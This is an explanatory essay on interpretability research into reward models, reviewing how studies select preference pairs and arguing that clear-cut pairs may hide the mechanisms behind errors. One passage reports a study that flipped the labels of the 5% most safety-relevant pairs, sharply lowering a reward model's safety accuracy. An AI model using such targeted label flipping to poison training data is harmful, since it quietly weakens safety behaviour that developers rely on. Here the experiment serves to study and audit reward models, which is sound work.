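# Clear-cut examples and the streetlight problem in research on how reward models work

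## Reward models, preference pairs and the question about easy examples

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because people cannot rate every answer a language model produces during training. The network learns from comparisons in which human raters, or other AI systems, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training pushes the network to score the preferred answer higher. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers and a label for the preferred one.

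The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. Reward models are mostly used for the rest, including style and other preferences that are hard to write down as rules. In the OpenAI research post *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) call reward models the predominant mechanism in RLHF and add that developers often do not deeply understand what these networks reward.

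### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model. They replace its final layer, which normally assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, with a scoring head. The scoring head is a single list of weights that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into one number.

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

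$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. This difference, the preferred answer's score minus the other's, is called the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 to about 73%, and 3 to about 95%.

Training minimises the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of

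$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}).$$

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the network ranks the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −3, the loss is about 3.05. If many judges vote on the same pair and 73 in 100 choose A, the loss is lowest when A scores one point above B. If the votes split evenly, it is lowest when the scores are equal. In principle, the margin therefore tracks how far judges agree, so studies often use a large margin as a sign that a pair is clear. A large margin can mislead, though, because it is the network's own output and a network can be confidently wrong.

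Raters may say that one answer is much better or only slightly better than another, but according to the RLHF Book, the most common practice is to discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer they preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term to the loss for the strength of the preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026), a test suite for reward models, discusses two uses of the models' scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In RLHF, the scores steer the language model's training. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the language model write a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a hard comparison, all the answers in a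 group can score within a tenth of a point of one another. The division then stretches these small gaps to the same scale as large ones, and the language model still learns from them.

Some reward models have no scoring head. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a shift towards generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict on which of two answers is better, often after some reasoning. When they trained both kinds on the same preference data, the generative one ranked answers considerably better, but most of that advantage disappeared when its verdicts were used as numerical rewards in training. Models with a scoring head are in some ways easier to analyse, because everything they compute ends in one number.

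### Tools for looking inside

Attribution divides the score into contributions from the network's parts without changing anything. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for this purpose, uses the fact that the scoring head is a fixed direction in the space of internal states. In the models Nadaf studied, each of 32 layers adds two vectors to a running total, one from an attention block, which moves information between words, and one from a block that processes each word's position separately. The score measures how far the final total points along the head's direction. Because the total is a sum, so is the score, and researchers can calculate each block's contribution to it. For a preference pair, they subtract one answer's contributions from the other's to break down the margin by block.

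In ablation, researchers switch off a block of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero, then run the network again and measure how much the score changes. A small change does not prove that the block normally does nothing, since other parts may make up for its loss.

Activation patching is a gentler intervention in which researchers run the network on one input, save the activity of a chosen part, and paste it into a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, distinguishes two directions. "Noising" pastes activity from an altered input into a run on the original, which shows where replacing the activity breaks the behaviour. "Denoising" pastes activity from the original into a run on the altered input, which shows where doing so restores the behaviour.

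With ordinary language models, researchers have to construct the second input themselves, but a preference pair already includes one. Its two answers respond to the same prompt, and a label marks which is supposed to score higher. Researchers can therefore move activity from the run on the worse answer into the run on the better one and measure how much of the margin disappears. Nadaf counts it as an advantage of studying reward models that this contrast comes ready-made. It is rougher than a hand-built contrast, though, because two real answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy, and a patch may carry over several of those differences at once.

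Attribution and patching can give very different results for the same network. On one helpfulness pair, Nadaf found that a block in the last layer had the largest share of the margin, 5.60 points, but patching the late blocks had almost no effect. The largest patching effect, about 30 points, came from a block in the first layer. A single pair is weak evidence about reward models in general, but it is enough to show that a block's share of a score and the effect of patching that block are separate quantities.

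Another difficulty is that a block's activity is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. To address this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few active "features" drawn from a large stock. People can often name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In a reward model, researchers can also measure how each feature aligns with the scoring head to see whether it pushes scores up or down. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with an autoencoder built in, so that each score can be traced to a few features. The rewriting is approximate, and whatever it leaves out may still affect the score.

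### Clear pairs and hard pairs

A preference pair is clear when nearly all informed judges agree on which answer is better. For example, someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and one answer gives 100 °C and the other 50 °C.

"Hard pair" is a looser term for any pair that is difficult for people or for the reward model, and it covers cases with little in common. Suppose a woman asks what to tell her father, who has dementia and keeps asking where his late wife is. One answer advises her to tell him the truth gently each time, and the other advises her to comfort him without correcting him. This is a contested pair, because experienced carers could read both answers carefully and still disagree over how to weigh honesty against distress.

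In a close pair, the two answers are nearly equally good. For example, two packing lists for a weekend's camping might both cover the essentials, with one adding a spare torch and the other a spare pair of socks. If a rater has to pick one, the choice matters little, and another rater may well pick the other.

A hidden-difference pair looks like a close pair to a hurried rater, but one answer is far better. Suppose someone asks for a script to delete duplicate photographs. Both scripts are tidy and well explained, but one compares the contents of the files and the other compares only their names, so it will delete different photographs that share a name. Noticing this takes work. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) uses a formal model of raters with limited attention to distinguish comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", and points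 out that Bradley–Terry training treats both as small differences in reward. Contested pairs can be treated this way too, because if the votes divide evenly, the training target is a margin of zero, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

Other pairs are mislabelled. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, one answer is Canberra and the other is Sydney, and a rater picks Sydney by mistake. The comparison is easy for any informed person. But a reward model that gives Canberra the higher score will have a negative margin on this pair, so a researcher who sorts the dataset by margin will find it among the apparent failures.

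### Disagreement, stakes and error

Discussions of "hard cases" often fail to distinguish three properties of a pair: people disagree about it, much is at stake, and the reward model gets it wrong. Each can occur without the others. People may split evenly over two birthday rhymes for a cat, where the choice has no consequences and the reward model correctly puts the margin near zero. If someone asks whether to mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger cleaner, and one answer warns of toxic gas while the other recommends the mixture, the stakes are high, but judges agree and a reward model may have no trouble. And when a pub quiz asks for the capital of Australia, a reward model may wrongly score a long, confident answer naming Sydney above a short one naming Canberra, even though the stakes are trivial and nobody disputes the correct answer.

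A contested pair may have no single right answer, but a reward model can still be wrong about how judges would divide on it. If the judges split evenly and the model's margin is 3, it has in effect predicted that 95% of them would prefer the same answer. A score can also be right for one population of judges and wrong for another. Sodhi and colleagues examined reward models trained on two populations, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and one made up of experts on OpenAI's policies. They found that the model of ordinary users put more weight on concrete, usable output and less on accuracy. The two groups had also judged different prompts and answers, so taste may not explain the whole difference.

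The three properties may still tend to occur together. Xing argues that the comparisons that matter most for the safety of AI systems are often not the easiest, since an answer can be fluent and subtly misleading. Sodhi and colleagues give a real case in which a hidden difference and an error coincide. A reward model trained on people's judgements of how web pages look gave the higher score to the page with the better layout, even though its buttons were broken. Researchers need to measure how often this happens, and those who pick pairs by one property cannot assume that they have also picked them by the others.

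### The streetlight and the question

In an old joke, a drunk man is looking for his keys under a streetlight, and a policeman asks whether he lost them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the thing is likely to be. This isn't always foolish. Noam Chomsky has used the joke to describe science in general, since scientists can only look where they have light.

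Researchers who study the insides of neural networks already apply the streetlight image to their own work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, uses Stephen Casper's phrase "streetlight interpretability" to describe studying AI systems only under ideal conditions, such as with toy models and hand-picked results. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about tasks that researchers choose because they are simple to study.

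Clear preference pairs are the easiest place to study reward models, and there are good reasons to use them. Their labels are trustworthy, and their margins are usually large enough to measure against. If patching one block lowers a margin of 4 by 0.2, the change is 5% of the margin, and the researcher can compare it with the effects of other blocks. On a pair with a margin of 0.2, the same change wipes out the whole preference, and almost any other disturbance might do the same. But people look inside reward models largely to find out why they fail, and the failures may occur on other pairs. The question is whether mechanisms found on clear pairs also explain what a reward model does on hard ones, especially those it gets wrong.

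The reward model may use the same mechanisms on clear and hard pairs. On a clear pair, a part of the network that responds to correctness might add 3 points to the margin, and a part that responds to clarity might add 1. On a hard pair, the same two parts might contribute 1.2 and −1.1, which nearly cancel. If the mechanisms are the same, researchers could start with clear pairs for convenience and lose little.

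Other mechanisms may instead take over when the choice is less clear. Perhaps an obvious signal, such as a nonsensical sentence or a refusal to help, determines which answer the model prefers in most clear pairs. When both answers are fluent and helpful, that signal is absent, and the preference could depend on length, formatting or a confident tone. An account built on clear pairs would then be accurate for those pairs but would mislead anyone who used it to predict failures.

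Alternatively, hard pairs may be mostly noise. Their labels may be nearly random, and their small margins may be accidents of training, so that a second reward model trained on the same data from a different random start would rank many of these pairs the other way. Researchers who study only clear pairs would then miss very little.

A transfer test, which checks whether a mechanism found on one set of inputs also explains behaviour on another, could help distinguish these possibilities. If clear and hard pairs share mechanisms, patching the parts that matter on clear pairs should move the margins of hard pairs in the expected direction. If hard pairs depend on other mechanisms, those parts should matter less and a different set should matter consistently. If hard pairs are mostly noise, no set of parts should stand out across many pairs and several trained copies of the model. The answer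 may also vary with the type of pair. Noise could explain the results for the packing lists but not for the script that deletes the wrong photographs.

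## Which preference pairs published interpretability studies have used

Researchers who look inside reward models usually name a dataset, a filter and a number of preference pairs, but rarely explain why they chose those pairs. The filter limits what a study can find. If it removes every pair on which the reward model is unsure or wrong, the results cannot show whether the model relies on other mechanisms for those pairs.

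### The largest margins in a dataset

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an open reward model with about seven billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains about 160,000 human preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Riggs and Brinkmann dropped the longest conversations, scored the remaining 155,000 or so pairs, and kept the 2,000 (1.3%) with the largest difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer.

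If the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, as seems likely, this filter removes mistakes as well as close calls, because mistakes have negative margins. The remaining pairs are also far from typical. In the comments under the post, Riggs put the mean margin at 1.04 over the whole dataset and 1.36 over the 136,000 pairs in the model's training set. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 1.36 means an 80% probability that the preferred answer is better, so the model was only moderately confident about an average pair. The two figures imply a mean of about −1.1 on the 20,000 pairs outside the training set. Either the model did very badly on unfamiliar pairs or one of the figures is wrong.

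Riggs and Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders on six of the model's layers, with about 32,000 features in each. Because switching off every feature in turn would have taken too long, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation, to pick out 300 candidates. They then switched those off one at a time and measured the change in score.

Several of the features look like crude rules. One responds to the phrase "I don't know" and lowers the score. Switching it off raised one preferred answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. A group of features that respond to pieces of web addresses, such as "https" and the slashes after it, also lowers the score. An answer with made-up links scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Another feature raises the score when "no problem" follows "thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Switching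 off the features usually closed only part of these gaps. Riggs and Brinkmann also found more sensible features, including ones for correct grammar and for staying on topic.

The study lists the filter as a limitation because it would have led the researchers to miss many features that matter across the whole dataset. The researchers also warned that the tricks might not work in longer conversations, since all their test prompts were shorter than 100 tokens (words or word fragments).

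### Pairs in which the cue misleads

In a comment under the post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reported searching the HH training data for the strings behind two of the features. "https://" appeared only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940, so a rule that the answer with the link is worse would be wrong on 17% of these pairs. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230, so the equivalent rule would be wrong on 42% of those pairs, which is not much better than chance.

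The counts suggest where the reward model picked up its dislike of links, but they also identify the pairs on which that dislike should lead it astray. nostalgebraist listed several things that might happen inside the network on those pairs:

- The reward model never learned them well, and confidently gives the wrong answer.
- It does reasonably well, because the link feature pulls the score the wrong way but other features outweigh it.
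- It does reasonably well because the link feature is inactive or weaker on these pairs. In that case "links" is the wrong name for the feature, which must depend on more complicated conditions.
- It does reasonably well, but the autoencoder failed to learn the features that it uses. nostalgebraist thought this unlikely.

The reward model may also behave sensibly on answers that a chatbot would really write, and crudely only on the artificial ones that Riggs and Brinkmann made up to test it. Riggs thought this was the most likely explanation for the thank-you feature, because the assistant in the HH data had probably never used that phrase, though Riggs hadn't checked. Riggs also pointed to inconsistent labels in the dataset, the model's poor separation of good answers from bad, and the small size of the language model it was built on.

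Nobody could choose between these explanations using the 2,000 pairs in the study. If a link lowers the score of a good answer, it also lowers the margin of any pair in which that answer is preferred. Because the filter kept the pairs with the largest margins, it was more likely to exclude pairs like this, which would have been the most informative.

### Benchmark pairs and a single patched example

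Benchmarks are another common source of pairs. Their builders need labels they can defend, which favours pairs with a demonstrable difference between the answers. Nadaf tested the reward-lens library on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with about eight billion parameters. The test used about 695 pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

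Skywork's mean absolute margin was 4.5 for correctness, 5.2 for verbosity, 6.4 for helpfulness and 9.4 for safety. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 4.5 corresponds to a 98.9% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a margin of 9.4 to 99.99%. These averages ignore the sign, so a pair that Skywork ranked wrongly counts the same as one it ranked correctly by the same margin. They may also hide many pairs with small margins. ArmoRM's margins were between 0.02 and 0.10, but its scores are on a much smaller scale, so these figures don't show that its preferences were weak.

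Nadaf does not report how many of the 695 pairs the models ranked correctly. The paper gives accuracies of 93.5% for Skywork and 94.2% for ArmoRM on a separate set of diagnostic pairs.

One of Nadaf's measurements is biased toward clear pairs. The library scores the network's running total after each layer for both answers, and finds the first layer at which the gap between the two scores reaches half its final size. On Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through the network in all four categories. On ArmoRM the average was between 64% and 78%, with a much wider spread. When the final gap is close to zero, half of it means very little, and the library returns no value. The closest pairs can therefore be excluded unintentionally.

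A similar difficulty may affect the pairs that remain. ArmoRM's correctness pairs had the smallest average gap, the earliest halfway point and the widest spread. The network may handle correctness differently, but random variation in an early layer can also be enough to reach half of a small final gap.

The patching experiments used far fewer pairs. Nadaf patched only the first pair in each of three categories, on both models, and compared the ranking of blocks by patching effect with their ranking by share of the margin. The two rankings would agree if attribution predicted causal importance. Their correlations were −0.45, −0.26 and −0.07 on Skywork and −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08 on ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Attribution failed to predict the patching effects in all six cases, but these cover only three pairs.

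The running times explain why the study patched so few pairs. Attribution took about 10 seconds per pair and a full round of patching about 30 minutes, so patching all 695 pairs would have occupied one processor for two weeks per model. As a result, the finding based on the most pairs is the less informative one, which came from attribution. In each of the three categories, a block in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors to the margin on at least 192 of 200 pairs. Nadaf relies on patching for claims about causes.

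The patching copies activity position by position from one answer to the other, even though the two answers have different words in the same positions. Patching the first layers may therefore come close to replacing one text with the other, which could explain why those layers had such large effects on the helpfulness pair.

### Features that separate preferred from rejected answers

Other researchers keep most of their pairs and select features instead. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and ranked its features by

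$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ over all the preferred answers, $h_i^-$ is its total over all the rejected ones, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 that received a 5.

Because this formula sums over the whole dataset, it finds features that are active mostly in preferred answers or mostly in rejected ones. A feature that is active in the preferred answer of half the pairs and in the rejected answer of the other half scores zero, even if the reward model relies on it heavily in every pair. A feature for refusing a request could score zero this way in a dataset where refusing is sometimes right and sometimes overcautious.

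Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to give every pair a safety score, which is high when the preferred answer looks much safer than the rejected one. They flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed about the same. Flipping 5% of labels at random had almost no effect on safety accuracy. This is good evidence that the features track something the model learns from.

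For comparison, they also chose pairs by margin. Flipping 5% of the labels this way cut safety accuracy to 77.7% and chat accuracy from 89.4% to 57.5%. This is the closest these studies come to a result about margins. It suggests that a reward model learns much besides safety from the pairs with the largest margins, but it doesn't show how the model scores pairs with small margins.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores, treating them as noise. Removing 4% raised safety accuracy to 94.2% in the smaller model and 96.5% in the larger. Removing 10% helped slightly less, which they attributed to losing rare boundary cases that help a model generalise. That may be right, but the decline was less than one percentage point, and removing pairs at random changed the smaller model's accuracy by more than that.

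Two of the study's own examples show why boundary cases would be at risk. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred answer gives advice on writing dark descriptions, and the rejected one is a refusal, as if the request were about poisoning living things. The label is surely correct, but the pair gets a negative safety score because the refusal looks safer. In another pair, the preferred answer helps someone misuse another person's information. The method should remove bad labels like this one, but the pair's score is also negative, so the score alone does not distinguish it from the correctly labeled pair.

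*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes SARM, the reward model with a built-in autoencoder. Its developers trained it on 80,000 pairs from a public collection. To name its features, they ran it on RM-Bench and had GPT-4o describe the texts that activated each one. RM-Bench is a test set in which errors can be subtle and answers vary in style. The developers then chose the feature that best separated preferred from rejected answers on safety prompts and changed its weight in the scoring head. On RewardBench 2, this raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed other scores.

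The demonstration shows that someone can adjust a safety feature without disrupting the model's other preferences. But safety is among SARM's strongest areas. The largest version scores 91.3 on safety in RewardBench 2, compared with 63.9 on mathematics and 42.5 on following precise instructions. Adjusting a safety feature doesn't explain why the model fails more than half of the instruction-following tests.

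In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built about 2,500 preference pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They took another 2,000 each from PKU-SafeRLHF and a red-teaming dataset, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. They looked for features that were active much more often in preferred than in rejected answers, or the reverse, and kept 128 of each kind. A small network then scored each answer by its position along the 256 corresponding directions. With a nine-billion-parameter language model as the base, this method was right on 94.4% of the safety pairs, 93.6% of the truthfulness pairs and 90.2% of the red-teaming pairs.

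As a control in the same paper, Liu and colleagues picked the directions at random, and accuracy was still 93.0%, 90.7% and 88.0%. On pairs this easy, almost any 256 measurements of the network's internal state are enough to predict the preference well, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen features are the ones that matter. Harder pairs might show that the chosen directions work better than random ones, or that neither works.

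Liu and colleagues then used their reward model as a filter. A language model wrote one correct and one incorrect answer to each new question, and the reward model scored both. If the supposedly incorrect answer scored higher, they discarded the pair. This removes some mislabeled pairs, and the language models they trained on the remaining pairs did a little better. It also removes correctly labeled pairs that the reward model got wrong.

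### Starting from disagreements

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, study reward models without looking at their internal activity. They train a language model to read two answers and suggest behaviours, such as giving a step-by-step solution, that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. Another language model then adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's, by any amount.

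Between 38% and 48% of the suggestions passed on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. About 25% would pass if edits moved the scores up and down at random. The explanations therefore contain real information, but more than half fail a fairly lenient test.

About four fifths of the training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and the rest came from two collections about known weaknesses of reward models. He et al. ordered each pair by the reward model's own scores, regardless of the original label, so the data still included pairs the model had misjudged. They did not report whether explanations passed less often when the two scores were close.

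In their search for biases, He and colleagues went further and used only the errors. They took 50 pairs and kept a suggestion only if it passed both edits and the reward model disagreed with the human label. For RM-Mistral-7B, this led to six patterns:

- padding an answer with words that add little
- using polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details back
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
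- sounding decisive
- attaching precise figures to uncertainty

They also summarised explanations from 100 pairs not selected for disagreement, and found 15 patterns for the same reward model. Some are virtues, such as answering directly and correcting false premises. Others closely resemble the patterns from the errors: padding, broader context than the question needs, and explicit statements of confidence. This suggests that the reward model's mistakes come partly from tendencies that also appear on ordinary pairs, which fits shared mechanisms better than separate ones.

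The comparison is rough because the samples are small and language models grouped and filtered both lists, with different instructions for each. The labels may also be a problem. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI system, so for any pairs from that dataset, disagreeing with the "human" label means disagreeing with another model.

He et al. tested whether the six patterns were useful. They rewrote rejected answers to include the patterns, mixed these pairs with ordinary ones and trained the reward model further. Its accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data alone raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted pairs account for only 2.5 points of the gain.

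### Scoring every word, and describing whole datasets

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing pairs in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Models based on Llama 3 had about 128,000 possible answers, and those based on Gemma had about 256,000. Any two tokens can form a pair, so the larger vocabulary contains about 33 billion pairs.

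Many of these pairs have close scores. One small model gave "love" 4.34 and "wonder" 4.09, which corresponds to a 56% probability that "love" is preferred. Because there is no correct answer, Christian and colleagues compared the scores with votes from a website where people choose between concepts, people and things. They found that reward models with similar training could rank words very differently, and that scores varied more among well-liked words than among disliked ones. The models also gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including "homosexuals" and "Jews", which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training models to avoid harmful content. A researcher using a fixed set of clear pairs would have noticed the low scores only if the answers included those words.

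Christian and colleagues could score every possible answer only because they limited answers to one word. A reward model in normal use scores whole paragraphs, where correctness, length and tone can conflict. They extended some of the work to longer strings with an automated search, but nobody can score every possible paragraph. They also studied only the scores, not the computations behind them.

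Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied whole preference datasets. They used sparse autoencoders to describe how the two answers in each pair differ, then measured which differences predicted the raters' choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of an opaque model's predictive performance. Preferences could differ between datasets. For example, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but the raters behind the HH data did not. This approach keeps the difficult pairs, but it describes the raters, and a reward model trained on their choices may have learned something else.

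The table lists the designs used to examine reward models. None of them breaks down its results by how much human judges agreed, or its explanations by margin.

| Study | Pairs or answers | Selection | Scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | 2,000 from HH | Largest score differences among about 155,000 | Not reported; probably all, because of the filter |
| Nadaf | About 695 from RewardBench; patching on 3 | By topic; first pair in each of three topics for patching | Not reported for these pairs |
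| Shi and colleagues | About 102,000 on safety | Features with the largest overall contrast | 92.3% and 94.9% on RewardBench safety |
| *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* | 80,000 for training; RM-Bench for naming features | One safety feature for the steering test | 73.6 overall on RewardBench 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | About 6,500 on truthfulness and safety | Features with the largest difference in frequency | 90.2% to 94.4% |
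| He and colleagues | 300 test pairs; 50 for finding biases | Disagreements with the label, for biases only | Not reported |
| Christian and colleagues | Every token as a one-word answer | None among the answers | No correct answer exists |

### Small open models with a single score

These researchers also had a limited choice of reward models. All the models in the table give a single number as their final score. Most have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest, in Christian and colleagues' sample, has 27 billion. Christian and colleagues wrote that no major industrial or non-profit laboratory had openly released a reward model, but Nvidia had released one with 340 billion parameters in 2024. Christian and colleagues took nine of their ten models from the top twenty on RewardBench's ranking, so they too began with models that do well on that benchmark's pairs.

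The tools further limit which reward models researchers can study. Nadaf's library measures everything along the direction of the scoring head. It cannot handle nonlinear heads or generative reward models, which have no scoring head. Outsiders cannot access companies' private reward models, whatever their design.

Small models and clear pairs may bias the results in opposite directions. The net effect is hard to know, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. A small network may depend more on surface cues because it cannot follow a difficult argument or notice a subtle bug. Riggs called the HH reward model "very dumb" and did not expect to find the same silly features in one behind ChatGPT. If that is right, studies of small models overstate the role of crude cues. Clear pairs could lead studies to understate it, since the better answer is often better on several cues at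 once, and the pair then doesn't show whether a crude cue would outweigh the others.

### The case against convenient examples, and the case for them

Complaints about convenient test cases are older than most of this work. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 300 papers in *Toward Transparent AI* and objected that researchers often illustrate a method with a few highly selected examples and judge it by its best results. The streetlight complaints from Casper and from Sharkey and colleagues also apply to easy preference pairs. SparseRM's random directions illustrate how, when the data are easy enough, a method can succeed for reasons that have little to do with its account of the network.

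There is still a good case for starting with clear pairs, partly because researchers know the right answer. When "Thank you. No problem!" raises the score of a correct statement about Paris, the reward model has clearly made a mistake. If the same words raised the score of one answer in a contested pair, such as the advice about the father with dementia, it would be much less clear what to conclude.

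A strong signal matters even more while the tools are unreliable. In Nadaf's tests, attribution and patching disagreed on a benchmark whose pairs have an average margin of several points. Researchers who can't yet explain those pairs consistently are unlikely to explain a pair with a margin of 0.1. If they started with hard pairs and found nothing, they wouldn't know whether the network had no consistent mechanism or the method had failed.

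None of these researchers fully argues for using clear pairs. Shi and colleagues come closest, reasoning that features relevant to safety should differ most between preferred and rejected answers. Neel Nanda argues more generally for starting with simple cases in *The Case for Analysing Toy Language Models* (2022), because researchers make progress faster on very small networks and can then look for the same mechanisms in larger ones. Nanda's argument concerns small networks rather than easy inputs, but much the same reasoning applies to clear pairs, as long as researchers treat their results as hypotheses about hard pairs until they have checked them there.

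A first attempt at that step would take little work for the HH reward model. A text search finds the 199 pairs in which only the preferred answer has a link, and the labels already exist. Riggs and Brinkmann have published their code and autoencoders. Someone would need to read the pairs and remove any with bad labels, then check how the model scores the rest, whether the link features are active, and what happens to the margins when those features are switched off.

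## What selecting clear pairs does to inference

The largest-margin filter on the HH data probably dropped pairs in which one cue, such as a web link, moved the score in the opposite direction from the rest of the answer. How much a researcher loses by dropping these pairs depends on how the reward model combines its cues. A model with two cues is enough to show why.

Suppose a reward model compares answers A and B on correctness and style. Let $c$ be +1 if A is the more correct answer and −1 if B is, and let $s$ be +1 or −1 in the same way for style. Counting the margin as A's score minus B's, suppose that

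$$m = 2c + s.$$

When A is correct and better written, the margin is 3. When A is correct but B is better written, it is 1. Swapping A and B gives margins of −3 and −1. This model always scores the correct answer higher, but by less when the other answer is better written.

### What the scores leave open

A researcher who keeps only pairs with margins of at least 2 in absolute value is left with margins of 3 and −3, and the two cues agree in all of these pairs. A second reward model with $m = c + 2s$ would give the same margins on every one of them. On conflict pairs, it reverses the first model's ranking and always scores the better-written answer above the correct one. More clear pairs wouldn't help tell the models apart, since any two weights that add up to 3 fit those pairs equally well. Even $5c - 2s$ fits, though it penalizes good style.

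Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the same problem arises when reward models learn from labelled pairs. If two features of the answers always go together in the training data, no method can separate their effects. Usually they go together only most of the time, so separating their effects is slow but possible. To measure the effect of this correlation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took UltraFeedback answers with ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated labels from a known formula, with a quarter of the weight on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions. Then they varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training pairs and tested on pairs where the correlation was negative.

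Accuracy on those test pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training pairs, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the drop. The gap between the two kinds of test pairs was already almost five points with no correlation, so part of it has some other cause. Still, the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, well inside the range where accuracy fell.

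Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, quantify the problem with a measure they call connectivity. It is low when two candidate reward functions can differ a lot on the answers that matter at test time while hardly differing on the pairs in the data. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary least. In the two-cue example this is $2q$, where $q$ is the share of conflict pairs (up to a half). An even mix gives 1, a dataset with 5% conflict pairs gives 0.1, and clear pairs alone give 0. Their bound on the error of the learned margins has connectivity in the denominator, so the bound is ten times as large with 5% conflict pairs as with an even mix, and there is no bound with clear pairs alone.

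Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF led to larger margins (10.5 against 8.8) than SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences, but it had less than a tenth of SHP's connectivity and led to lower accuracy (74.8% against 78.4%). This suggests that large margins can't make up for a narrow range of comparisons, though the study used only four datasets, and the PKU pairs are about safety while the test pairs are more general.

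Keeping only the hard pairs would create the reverse problem. In the two-cue model, the cues oppose each other in every pair with a margin of 1 or −1, so $3c + 2s$ fits these pairs as well as $2c + s$ does. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues found that connectivity fell both when the rejected answers were mostly very bad and when they were mostly very good.

### Removing a cue

Interventions can distinguish the two models. Suppose the researcher finds the part of the network that carries style and switches it off, setting $s$ to 0. On a clear pair, the margin drops from 3 to 2 in the first model and from 3 to 1 in the second. Switching off correctness instead leaves margins of 1 and 2, respectively. Each drop equals the weight of the feature that was switched off, so the researcher can predict the margin of a correct but badly written answer, +1 in the first model and −1 in the second,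 without looking at any conflict pairs.

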